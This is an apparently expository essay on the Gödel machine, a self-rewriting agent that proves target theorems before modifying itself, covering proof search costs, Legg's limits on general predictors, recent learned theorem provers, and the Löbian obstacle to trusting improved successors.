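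| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability theory, statistics and operations on strings | The rules for calculating an expected value |
| Initial state | The bits in storage at cycle 1 | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The function u | The sum of expected rewards given above |

The environment axioms can be very weak, allowing every computable distribution, or so strong that they predict every input exactly. Stronger axioms make more theorems provable, but they are also more likely to be false.

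### How a program can contain its own description

The initial-state axioms describe all the software, including the axioms themselves. A full listing of the program would therefore seem to have to contain a listing of that listing, and so on without end.

The way out is to store a recipe for the listing instead of the listing itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, explain the method with a quine, a program that prints its own code. This is one in the programming language Python:

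```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole line, and %r marks a gap in it. The last instruction fills the gap with the template, quotation marks included, and turns %% into %. The result is the original line. The program uses the template twice, once as the text to print and once as the content of the gap, so it needs no further copy.

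This follows from Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. For every computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f turns any program x into one that prints x, then e prints itself. Zhang and colleagues also consider an f that turns x into a program that simulates x for a limited number of steps, in which case e simulates itself.

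A Gödel machine can use the same method to reconstruct its starting code and read whichever bits are needed for a proof. It can also read its current storage directly.

### The six instructions for building a proof

A Gödel machine searches among proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs, whereas AIXItl and Hutter search try proofs as raw strings. It searches programs because a short program can output a long proof. For example, in the first section's small system for even numbers, the proof that 2,000,000 is even has 1,000,001 lines, but a loop of a few instructions can output all of them.

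A proof technique can read all of the storage and calculate freely in its notes. Six special instructions control the proof and the switch:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| get-axiom(n) | Adds the n-th axiom to the proof |
| apply-rule(k, m, n) | Applies rule k to lines m and n and adds the result, or stops the technique if the rule does not fit |
| delete-theorem(m) | Deletes line m to free storage, so later steps cannot use it |
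| set-switchprog(m, n) | Copies bits m to n of the notes into switchprog |
| state2theorem(m, n) | Adds a line stating what bits m to n of the storage contain |
| check() | Tests whether the last line is a target theorem and, if so, prepares the switch |

Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005), manages without delete-theorem, but the whole proof then has to fit into storage.

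A technique can only add a line that is an axiom, an observation or the result of a rule. Unlike AIXItl, the machine therefore doesn't need to check finished proofs and only has to look at the last line.

The instruction state2theorem lets the machine use facts it has observed without deriving them from its initial state. This is useful for both inputs and programs, because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it prints. Each resulting statement includes the time of the observation. In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls the instruction at cycle 7,770,000 and gets a statement about cycle 7,775,555, because checking and reading the clock took 5,555 cycles.

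Some bits change while the machine reads them. The pointer to the next instruction, for example, changes with every step of the reading routine. Before reading, state2theorem therefore checks whether the requested bits will stay constant, and does nothing if they won't. The machine may still be able to deduce their values from its code. Steunebrink met the same difficulty in practice. He told Muehlhauser that automated reasoning methods commonly assume their data won't change during the reasoning. By default, his own system interrupts a process before inspecting it, and has about 50 million opportunities a second to do so on an ordinary desktop computer.

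### The target theorem

Before the machine can run switchprog, it has to prove a statement of this form:

```
  u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁) ]
> u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁) ]
```

The symbol ⊕ means "with this change". The first line is the utility of the machine's state at a time t₁ with the switchbit set to 1, which makes the machine hand control to switchprog. The second line is the utility of the same state with the switchbit set to 0, which lets the machine carry on as before. This second utility includes the value of any other rewrites the proof searcher might find later.

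Suppose a machine has 1,000 cycles left and earns a reward of 1 per cycle. It has found rewrite A, which would raise this to 2. If the proof searcher keeps running, it will find rewrite B after another 100 cycles, which would raise the reward to 3. Ignoring the cost of the switches, the possible totals are:

| What the machine does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Continues unchanged and switches to B after 100 cycles | 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 |
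| Switches to a version of A without a proof searcher | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 |
| Switches to a version of A that keeps the searcher and finds B after 100 cycles | 100 × 2 + 900 × 3 = 2,900 |

The target theorem is true for the version of A that keeps the searcher but false for the version that deletes it, even though the version that deletes it doubles the current reward. If finding B took 600 cycles instead of 100, continuing unchanged would be worth only 1,800, so the theorem would also be true for the version that deletes the searcher.

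The machine only has to prove which of these totals is larger, so it does not have to calculate them. Both totals use the present utility function, even if the rewrite would install a new one, so high rewards under the new function do not count in the rewrite's favor.

Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >. The machine then changes itself whenever it can prove that the change will not make things worse.

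The time t₁ lies in the future because the machine keeps running while it reasons, so a proof about its present state would be out of date by the time it was finished. The technique therefore chooses a later time and proves a statement about the machine's state then. When the technique calls check(), the routine determines whether it can set the switchbit before t₁. If t₁ is too early for that, the proof has expired and the routine does nothing. Otherwise, it sets the switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁ and starts switchprog.

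### The initial proof search

The first proof searcher is a form of Levin search in which the candidates are proof techniques. The user gives each technique w a probability P(w). If the language has K instructions and all are equally likely, a technique with l instructions has probability K^(−l). The search then proceeds in phases:

```
In phase i = 1, 2, 3, …
    for every proof technique w with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i):
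        run w for at most 2^i · P(w) steps
        undo its changes to the notes
```

Suppose w needs f(k) steps to produce a proof of difficulty k. It finishes in the first phase in which 2^i · P(w) is at least f(k). As in the version of Levin search that doubles its budget, the earlier phases and the size of the last one can each double the time, which gives

```
search time ≤ 4 · f(k) / P(w)
```

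plus the time for undoing changes, which is not much longer than the time for running the techniques. Schmidhuber writes the bound as O(f(k)/P(w)) and shortens it to O(f(k)), because 1/P(w) does not depend on k.

The factor 1/P(w) is the same kind of exponential constant as in Levin search. With 16 equally likely instructions and a technique that runs for 2^20 steps (about a million), the limits are:

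| Instructions in the technique | P(w) | Steps, at most | At a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^(−20) | 2^41 | 37 minutes |
| 10 | 2^(−40) | 2^61 | 73 years |
| 15 | 2^(−60) | 2^81 | 77 million years |

These figures leave out the time for undoing changes and the cycles that go to the problem solver.

The bound also assumes that the technique works no matter when it starts. A technique that reads the machine's inputs may produce different proofs at different times. One that always sets t₁ to cycle 5,000 is useless after that cycle, but one that reads the clock and adds a fixed delay can succeed at any time.

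### One rewrite from start to finish

Schmidhuber's example of a simple rewrite is to make a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. Suppose the subroutine takes 200 cycles, and the searcher calls it once in every 1,000. A new version gives the same results in 100 cycles. After about 10^12 cycles, the search gives enough time to a proof technique that can justify the replacement:

1. The technique reads the clock and sets t₁ to 1,100,000 cycles from now, since it needs about a million cycles to build the proof.
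2. It writes a short program in its notes and copies it into switchprog. This program overwrites the old subroutine with the new one, sets the switchbit back to 0 and returns control to the proof searcher.
3. It uses state2theorem to record that the old subroutine is still in place, and proves from the hardware axioms that nothing will change it before t₁.
4. It proves that both subroutines always give the same result and that the new one takes 100 cycles fewer.
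5. It proves that the replacement takes 2,000 cycles, so 20 calls are enough to recover the cost, and that the machine will make many more calls than that.
6. It proves that the faster search increases expected reward by more than the replacement costs. The last line of the proof is the target theorem.
7. It calls check(), which finds that there are nearly 100,000 cycles left before t₁. The routine sets the switchbit to 1, waits for t₁ and starts switchprog.
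8. The replacement takes place, and the search resumes where it stopped. What used to take 1,000 cycles now takes 900.

Schmidhuber suggests that such a proof may be easy because the replacement takes negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime. Step 6 still requires more than proving that the new search is faster. A faster search helps only if it may lead to another useful rewrite and if making that rewrite sooner increases reward, and the axioms must be strong enough to prove both.

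The proof searcher remains after this rewrite, so it can store the successful technique and reuse it in later searches, as OOPS reuses its earlier solutions.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

A program that accepts every improvement it finds can get stuck with a small gain that rules out a larger one. Schmidhuber proved in his Global Optimality Theorem that a Gödel machine avoids this if the utility function can be written in the formal language and the formal system is consistent. Any rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem is then "globally optimal", meaning that starting switchprog at once has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative.

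In the proof, the machine can either switch now or keep searching, and the second option includes every alternative that the search could later produce. Schmidhuber argues that if one of these alternatives were worth waiting for, a consistent system could not have proved that switching now is better. *The New AI*, another of his papers, concludes that none of them is worth waiting for.

The theorem calls a rewrite "globally optimal" by comparing it only with what the machine would achieve if it kept searching, not with the best program that exists. A poor proof searcher makes the condition easier to meet, because it lowers the value of continuing to search. If the searcher would find nothing more in the machine's lifetime, a rewrite that raises the reward by 1% can be globally optimal, even if another program would double it. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the optimality is relative to the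 initial proof searcher.

The theorem also leaves out the time the machine has already spent, because both sides of the inequality begin at t₁. Suppose a machine runs for 1,000 cycles and its problem solver would earn a reward of 1 per cycle if it ran alone. The proof searcher takes half the cycles, which reduces the reward to 0.5 per cycle. After 900 cycles, the machine finds a rewrite that deletes the searcher and earns 2 per cycle. Over the remaining 100 cycles, switching would earn 200, while continuing would earn 50 if the search found nothing else. The target theorem is true, and the rewrite is globally optimal. But the machine earns 450 + 200 = 650 over its whole life, compared with the 1,000 it would have earned without a proof searcher. The theorem doesn't limit how long the machine takes to reach its first rewrite. The only limit is the bound on the initial search, which includes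 a factor of 1/P(w).

### From provable to true

The proof of the theorem also has a gap. It moves from "the system proves that switching is better" to "switching is better", a step that requires the system to be sound. Consistency guarantees only that the system does not also prove the opposite.

In some cases, consistent axioms are enough to ensure that a target theorem is true if the machine proves it. Suppose the axioms specify when the machine will stop running and determine exactly how it and its environment will behave until then. A finite calculation can then settle which side of the target theorem is larger, and a system that includes ordinary arithmetic can reproduce that calculation as a proof. If the target theorem were false, the system could prove its negation, so a consistent system could not also prove the theorem.

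This argument fails if the machine's life has no fixed end. In the first section's example, the machine has a false axiom that a certain program eventually halts. It uses the axiom to prove that waiting for a reward is better than taking a smaller one now, so it makes a mistaken rewrite and waits forever. This can happen even though the system is consistent. No observation ever contradicts the axiom, because the program could always halt later.

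Assuming that the proof system is sound, rather than only consistent, closes the gap, because any target theorem it proves is then true by definition. Soundness is a stronger assumption, and the machine cannot prove it from within the system, since it cannot prove even that the system is consistent. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* traces this limit on consistency proofs to the end of Gödel's 1931 paper. Later papers have kept the weaker assumption. Zhang and colleagues, who extend the theorem to their own design for a self-improving program, write that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison".

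For a machine that acts in the world, soundness also requires the axioms about hardware and environment to be true. Suppose an axiom states that pressing a lever always brings a reward of 3, but the lever is broken. The axioms may still be consistent, and the machine may prove from them that it should delete its other software and press the lever forever. If it can still reason after the first press, state2theorem can add the observation that no reward came. The system then contains a contradiction, which in standard logic makes every statement provable, including a target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these problems. If the axiom gives the reward a probability of 99%, a press without a reward does not contradict it. The machine can still make a bad rewrite if the true probability is much lower.

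## Would the Gödel machine remove the overhead

Schmidhuber puts the slowdowns of Levin search, Hutter search and AIXItl at typically far more than 10^1000, and he argues that a Gödel machine can escape them if it can prove that the necessary speed-ups are useful. For a machine that runs on a physical computer, the argument needs four premises:

1. The slow parts of the agent lie in code that the machine may change.
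2. The rewrites that would remove the slowdown have proofs that they are useful.
3. The machine finds such a proof in time.
4. The gain from the rewrite is larger than the cost of the search.

### The slow code is open to change

A Gödel machine meets this condition because it can rewrite both its problem solver and its proof searcher, whereas AIXItl and Hutter search cannot replace theirs.

Schmidhuber adds that Hutter search proves more than it needs to. Given one number to factor, it looks for programs that provably factor every number. A Gödel machine only has to prove what affects its own reward, so it could adopt a method that works only for that number.

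His main example is a machine whose problem solver is AIXItl. AIXItl's long set-up earns nothing, and the Gödel machine's utility function counts every cycle of it. Suppose that pressing a lever earns the highest possible reward, and that the machine has an axiom to this effect. The proof can then be short:

1. Each press earns 1, and no action can earn more than 1 in the same time.
2. The set-up earns 0.
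3. No program that the search might find later can earn more than pressing the lever from now on.
4. Waiting for such a program loses at least one press, so switching now is better.

The machine abandons the set-up and presses the lever for the rest of its life. AIXItl alone could not do this, because it has to complete its set-up before it acts. But the proof depends on an axiom about the lever that AIXItl lacks, and a designer who knew that much could have written the lever-pressing program directly. The new program no longer learns, so the machine has removed the overhead by giving up universality.

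The premise about changeable code therefore holds, except that the machine cannot replace its initial proof searcher until that searcher has found a proof. The initial searcher must do all the computation needed to find the first proof.

### Useful rewrites have proofs

Gödel's theorem implies that any sound formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Schmidhuber accepts that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computation must ignore improvements that it cannot prove useful. He also accepts that some environments and utility functions have no provable target theorem, and he cites Blum's theorem that some functions have no fastest program.

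Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. Schmidhuber writes that, on a strict reading, this might mean only trivial improvements are provable. He replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a Gödel machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

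This reply is correct, but a finite number of cases can still be too many to check. Two subroutines that take a 128-bit input could differ on any of about 3 × 10^38 inputs, so a practical proof has to cover all of them at once. Many programs have such proofs. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a method that works for every program.

Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. He imagines an agent with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it may be able to prove that setting off now and working out the details later is better than going hungry. Löb's theorem is a further obstacle to rewriting the proof searcher itself, because the machine has to rely on proofs that its successor will find.

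### Legg's limits on general predictors

General learners face a stricter limit. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence generated by a program of at most n bits must itself have about n bits or more, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Learning a sequence here means eventually making no more errors on it. For any predictor, a program only slightly longer can generate a sequence on which every prediction is wrong. If the predictor is much shorter than n bits, that program has at most n bits, so the predictor fails on a sequence it was supposed to learn.

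Legg then showed that, beyond some n, a formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor has this ability. If it could, a short program could search through the system's proofs until it found one about such a predictor, and then print the predictor. The program would need to contain only the formal system and n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. It would therefore be a short description of a predictor that has no description much shorter than n bits. This is impossible for large n, so the system cannot contain such a proof, even though such predictors exist.

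Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine. His theorem assumes only that the system is consistent, but the argument needs it to be sound, because a proof of a false statement could lead the program to a short predictor that lacks the ability. The argument also implies that each bit of new axioms can raise the limit by only about one.

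Legg extends both results to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict its rewards. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

The theorem rules out any Gödel machine rewrite justified by a proof that the new predictor learns every sequence up to, say, 2,000 bits. Other improvements remain possible because the target theorem only compares two courses of action. For example, the machine could prove that a new predictor gives the same answers as the old one in half the time, without proving how much either can learn.

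Legg also showed that the sequences that require complex predictors are practically impossible to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program prints the first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. But this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, so it is far too slow to use. For sequences that a computer could produce in practice, the obstacle is finding a fast predictor.

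### Proof and evidence

In response to the limits on provability, Schmidhuber argues that when a rewrite can't be proven useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is true of proof, since people who reason from the same axioms face the same limits. But people also adopt methods without proof when those methods have worked in tests.

In Schmidhuber's own field, for example, the case for using LSTM networks rested on experiments, and nobody had to prove that the networks would succeed on the next task. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* reports that LSTMs solved, in nearly all trials, problems that earlier recurrent networks hardly ever solved. After training on strings of n a's, n b's and n c's with n up to 10, they correctly predicted such strings for n up to 1,000 and beyond.

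A Gödel machine can use evidence too, if its axioms connect past results with future ones. Suppose its old method solves 60% of tasks, and a new one has solved 9 out of 10 test tasks. The machine can record these results as theorems. Suppose also that an axiom gives the new method a fixed but unknown success rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before the tests. The probability that the new method solves the next task is then (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 83%. If the two methods use the same amount of computation, the machine can prove that switching has the higher expected utility.

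Schmidhuber makes the same general point when he answers doubts about formal proof in an uncertain world. He notes that researchers have proved many properties of learning methods for random environments.

If the machine has an axiom that future tasks will resemble the test tasks, and they don't, it may make a bad rewrite on the basis of a valid proof. People often make the same assumption, but they can drop it when a method stops working. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm similarly undoes changes that have not raised reward. A weaker axiom, such as that the environment follows some computable distribution, is less likely to be false. But if the machine weighs all those distributions as AIXI does, it has to reason about expected rewards that no program can compute.

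Many small improvements to a Gödel machine are provably useful, and so are larger ones when its axioms are strong. It is doubtful that the same is true of a rewrite that would make a universal agent fast while keeping it universal.

### The cost of the first proof

If the language for proof techniques has 64 equally likely instructions, each extra instruction multiplies the time of the initial search by 64, or 2^6. On a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, this gives:

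| Instructions in the technique | Search factor | Search time per step of the technique | Search time if the technique runs for a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2^60 | about 1 second | 13 days |
| 12 | 2^72 | 79 minutes | 150 years |
| 15 | 2^90 | 39 years | 39 million years |
| 20 | 2^120 | about 40 billion years | 4 × 10^16 years |

These figures leave out the factor of up to 4 in the search bound. Twenty instructions is probably far too few for a technique that proves two subroutines equivalent and then compares expected rewards. The Towers of Hanoi program that OOPS found had ten, but its language already contained instructions for moving disks.

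One reply is to give the machine a better starting bias. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems a designer should add as axioms, so that the machine does not have to prove them. Suppose eight of the 20 instructions only prove a lemma. If the designer supplies the lemma and the technique can fetch it with two instructions, 14 instructions remain, and the search time per step falls from about 40 billion years to 224 days.

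The designer can also shorten the search by raising the probabilities of the instructions it needs. If each of the 20 instructions had a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/64, the factor would be 2^40, and the search for a technique that runs for a million steps would take about a second. But the probabilities can add up to at most 1, so raising some means lowering others, and the designer must already know roughly what the proof will look like to choose which to raise. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* acknowledges that a practical Gödel machine's axioms and proof searcher probably need to be chosen carefully. Reusing successful techniques does not help the machine find its first proof.

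Another reply is to start with an ordinary problem solver instead of AIXItl. The machine can then act sensibly from its first cycle, even if the proof search never succeeds. But the search won't find a proof any sooner, and it takes computing time away from the solver.

### Finding a fast universal replacement

Legg's argument also implies a lower limit on the computation needed to find a fast predictor that is still general. He notes that his result on complexity holds for measures that include running time. One such measure is a program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes per symbol. The program that contradicts a predictor is only slightly longer and slower than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more, so if it is fast, it must be long.

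Suppose a proof technique of k bits runs for f steps and writes a fast predictor of this kind. We could then build a second predictor that reruns the technique before every symbol. It would have about k bits and take about f steps per symbol, so its complexity would be about k + log₂ f. This complexity must also be at least about n, so 2^k · f is at least about 2^n. The initial search takes roughly 2^k · f steps to find the technique, so it takes at least about 2^n steps.

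The search for a fast replacement therefore takes at least 2^n steps, apart from a constant factor that depends on the machine's starting software. Like Hutter search, the machine only moves the exponential running time into an additive constant. This limit applies to a search that starts without knowledge of the environment. If the starting software or the machine's inputs already contain useful information, the search does not have to find that information. The limit also assumes that the predictor must learn every sequence in the class, so a predictor that fails on some may be much easier to find.

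Hutter expected it to be very difficult to eliminate 2^l without giving up universality. He also speculated that evolution, with its enormous computing power, may have encoded something like the number Ω in our genes. The first n binary digits of Ω compactly encode the answers to 2^n undecidable problems. A computer can approach Ω from below, but the time it needs to reach the first n digits grows faster than any computable function of n. If our genes do encode something like Ω, nobody could derive an efficient algorithm from a simple definition of intelligence, because the definition would lack the necessary information.

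Hutter suggests adding information from our genes or brain structure to the system. He offers no evidence that genes contain useful information that cannot be computed. But a Gödel machine would have trouble even if the information were computable but took so long to compute that a machine starting from a short program would not find it in its lifetime.

### Learned theorem provers

Schmidhuber answered the objection that AI systems could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help by pointing to important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, that depend heavily on automated search. The objection is much weaker now, because training makes provers built on neural networks more likely to try useful proof steps, as a better starting bias would.

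*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes the early stages of this progress. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold in 2025. Both write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, used general-purpose language models instead of specialised provers. Their program gives a model access to Lean and lets it keep revising a proof until a checker accepts it or the budget runs out. With GPT-5.5 on PutnamBench and GPT-5.6 Sol on the other tests, it achieved these results:

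| Test | Solved |
|---|---|
| PutnamBench (undergraduate competition problems) | 670 of 672 |
| IMO 2026 | 6 of 6 |
| FATE-X (algebra at or beyond the level of a PhD qualifying exam) | 90 of 100 |
| Research conjectures with known solutions | 78 of 100 |
| FormalQualBench (theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam) | 14 of 23 |
| Conjectures listed as open | 8 of 236 |

*Numina Fuse* (2026) cites a leaderboard, as of 30 September 2026, on which several systems report solving all 672 PutnamBench problems.

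The longest accepted proof in Moalla and colleagues' work had 7,124 lines. Even with only two options per line, a blind search for a proof of that length would face 2^7,124 candidates, a number with more than 2,100 digits. On FATE-X, their method cost $38 per problem. They chose its design by comparing solve rates and costs, without a prior proof that it would work.

Progress on proofs about programs is closer to what a Gödel machine needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a benchmark of more than 12,000 tasks that require a model to write a program and prove that it meets a formal specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the benchmark's first results, from 2025 models such as GPT-5. In Dafny, a language whose verifier automates much of the proof, 82.2% of the tasks were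 solved by at least one model, compared with only 26.8% in Lean. GPT-5, the best single model on the Lean tasks, solved 17.9% of them.

By October 2026, a system called EasyProver had solved nearly all the tasks in two other benchmarks. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that it proved or refuted 597 of 600 statements about programs on one and settled all 189 tasks on the other, using an off-the-shelf model without further training. Because these benchmarks are now too easy to test such systems, the paper introduces a much harder one, with 2,045 programs translated from the language Rust.

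Large systems remain difficult. *Vero* (2026) asks agents to write and verify whole multi-module software projects. It attributes the agents' remaining failures to trouble organising large projects rather than a lack of skill at individual proofs. Its 43 projects include few programs that run concurrently or depend on timing. A Gödel machine is such a program, since its solver and searcher run side by side and its proofs have deadlines.

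A designer could use a learned prover as the initial proof searcher, because Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem applies to any initial searcher. A wrong suggestion would only waste time, since the machine never adds an invalid line to a proof. Splitting the search time equally between the learned prover and the original search would at most double the original time bound.

### How theorems about expected utility differ

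A competition problem is a precise statement with a known answer. A Gödel machine must search for a proof that justifies a given rewrite without any guarantee that one exists, so its task may be closer to the open conjectures, of which h1 settled about 3%. The comparison is rough, because people list conjectures as open after failing to settle them, whereas many small rewrites may be easy to justify.

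The target theorem also compares two values, that of switching and that of continuing. AIXItl only needs lower bounds on expected reward, which a computer can keep improving. If a Gödel machine calculates the two values separately, it needs a lower bound on the value of switching and an upper bound on the value of continuing. Under a universal prior, no computer can keep lowering that upper bound toward the true value, because it can't tell which of the programs still running will eventually produce a reward.

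The lever example avoids this problem because the lever already gives the maximum reward. A machine could also avoid it, and so justify a faster version of a subroutine, by proving that the new machine does everything the old one would have done, only sooner. Much of that proof is ordinary program verification, which learned provers increasingly handle well.

But each such rewrite may bring only a small gain. If every rewrite doubled the speed of AIXItl, the machine would need 100 of them to remove a factor of 2^100. Larger gains would require a different method, and the proof could then no longer rely on the new machine doing the same things sooner.

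In that case, the machine would also have to reason about its own proof searcher, since the value of continuing the search depends on which rewrites it might still find. This is harder if the searcher is a learned prover, which may contain billions of weights. It would be very difficult to prove a useful upper bound on what such a prover could discover over the next year.

Errors in the axioms are another danger. Moalla and colleagues' system disproved several statements that people had formalised wrongly, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis. People have since corrected most of them. If a Gödel machine's axioms contained a similar mistake, a capable prover might use it to prove a target theorem, and the machine would then carry out the rewrite.

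### When the search pays for itself

Suppose that a plain solver earns a reward of 1 per cycle for a lifetime of T cycles. A Gödel machine with the same solver spends a share s of its time on proof search. At cycle τ, it finds a rewrite that deletes the searcher and multiplies the solver's speed, and with it the reward, by k. Its total reward is

```
(1 − s) · τ + k · (T − τ)
```

This is more than T if

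```
τ / T < (k − 1) / (k − 1 + s)
```

If the search takes half the time and the rewrite doubles the speed, the machine does better than the plain solver only if it finds the rewrite within the first two thirds of its life. Other cases come to:

| Speed-up | Latest useful time if search takes half the cycles | Latest useful time if search takes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% of lifetime | 9% |
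| 10% | 17% | 50% |
| 2 times | 67% | 91% |
| 10 times | 95% | 99% |

Giving the proof search a smaller share of the machine's cycles leaves more for its other work but delays the proof. If the resulting rewrite doubles the machine's speed, the machine gets more done over its lifetime when the search needs less than a third of its lifetime cycles at a share of one half, or less than an eleventh at a share of one tenth.

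The calculation assumes that the machine stops searching after the rewrite. If the searcher continues to use half the time, a solver that is twice as fast earns 1 per cycle, the same as the plain solver. The machine then needs at least one more improvement to make up for what it lost during the search.

Schmidhuber argues that once the machine has made a useful rewrite "after some initial fraction" of its lifetime, the limits of its initial search need not matter. With the blind search described above, finding that rewrite can easily take longer than the whole lifetime. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second for 100 years has about 3 × 10^27 steps. A rewrite that doubles its speed must be found within the first half of those steps to make up for the time spent searching. If the proof technique runs for a million steps, the search bound guarantees that the rewrite will be found in time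 only for techniques of up to 11 instructions.

The result also depends on the starting solver. A machine that starts with AIXItl earns nothing during the set-up, so it loses no reward by searching. If a rewrite brings any reward during the machine's lifetime, the machine does better than AIXItl alone. An ordinary solver earns rewards from the beginning, so it is harder to beat.

The designer does not know in advance whether the search will succeed. If the search takes half the machine's time and never finds a useful rewrite, the machine loses half its reward. If it finds a rewrite that doubles its speed halfway through its life, it gains a quarter more reward. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the search is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above two thirds.

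Learned provers improve these odds for ordinary speed-ups. Moalla and colleagues spent $81.52 solving the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition. If it cost the same, a proof that doubled the speed of a program costing $1,000 a day to run would pay for itself in about four hours.

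## Can a Gödel machine trust an improved version of its own proof searcher

A faster proof searcher matters more for the overhead than any other rewrite, because every later improvement depends on the search. It is also the hardest rewrite to justify, because the new searcher will install further rewrites based on proofs that the current machine has not checked. The current machine therefore has to show that whatever the new searcher proves will be true.

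Suppose a machine has 1,000 cycles left and earns a reward of 1 per cycle. Its searcher will find a proof in favour of some rewrite R after 200 cycles, and a searcher twice as fast would find the same proof after 100. Ignoring the cost of the switches, the total reward depends on what R really earns:

| | R earns 2 per cycle | R earns 0 per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Present searcher | 200 + 800 × 2 = 1,800 | 200 |
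| Faster searcher | 100 + 900 × 2 = 1,900 | 100 |

The faster searcher gains 100 if the theorem about R is true and loses 100 if R is worthless. The machine has not found R yet, so it cannot examine R to check which is the case. It needs a general guarantee that the target theorems its formal system proves are true.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb published a theorem that limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Let T be a system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". The statement □φ → φ then means that if T proves φ, φ is true. Löb's theorem is:

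```
If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.
```

So T can show that its proofs of φ are reliable only if it already proves φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ.
2. Let T* be T with the extra axiom "φ is false". T* is consistent, because a contradiction derived from "φ is false" would amount to a proof of φ in T.
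3. T* proves that T does not prove φ. This follows from □φ → φ and the axiom that φ is false.
4. The reasoning in step 2 is elementary enough to carry out inside T*. T* therefore proves that if T does not prove φ, T* is consistent.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result T* is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 2. So T must prove φ after all.

If φ is "0 = 1", a system that proved its own soundness would prove that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1, so a consistent system cannot prove its own soundness. Adding "T is sound" to T as an axiom produces a new system that can rely on T's proofs but not on its own.

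Löb's theorem also holds for statements with a variable. If T proves that □φ(n) → φ(n) for every n, then T proves that φ(n) holds for every n. Let φ(n) be the target theorem for the n-th possible rewrite. A machine that could prove "every rewrite with a provable target theorem is worth making" would also prove that every rewrite is worth making, including one that erases all its software.

### One machine considering another

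In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents. Their agent takes an action only after proving in the theory T that the action achieves its goal. One possible action is to build a second agent that follows the same rule. The builder can prove from the new agent's code that it will act only on a proof in T. To conclude that those actions will achieve the goal, the builder must also prove that T is sound, which it cannot do in T. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor of the same design. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust between such agents as the ability to prove that a successor's conclusions will be true.

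AIXI does not have this problem, because its formula assumes that all its later actions will be the best ones. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied agents that treat their future versions as part of the environment and have to justify relying on them. Their simplified machine makes one observation and takes one action. It has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component called the suggester, which may propose another action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high. A verifier checks the proof, and the machine takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. The designer need not trust the suggester. If T, the theory used for the proofs, is sound, the machine's action never has lower expected utility than the fallback.

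Suppose machine A considers installing machine B, which has the same design and uses the same T. A's fallback has an expected utility of 0.5, and B's would bring 0.6. A needs to prove that installing B is worth at least 0.5, and the natural argument has four steps:

1. B's fallback is worth 0.6, which is more than 0.5.
2. B's code ensures that B either takes its fallback or takes an action that T proves to be at least as good.
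3. If T proves that an action is at least as good as B's fallback, then it is.
4. So B achieves at least 0.6, and installing it is worth at least 0.5.

The argument fails at step 3. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 3 for all of B's actions only if it proves that none of them is worse than B's fallback. The designer, who believes that T is sound, can accept all four steps and used the same argument to justify building A, but A itself cannot use it.

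A could avoid the question by predicting exactly what B will do, but this defeats the purpose if B is the better reasoner. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* describes the aim as reliable reasoning about future versions that may be far more intelligent than the current one.

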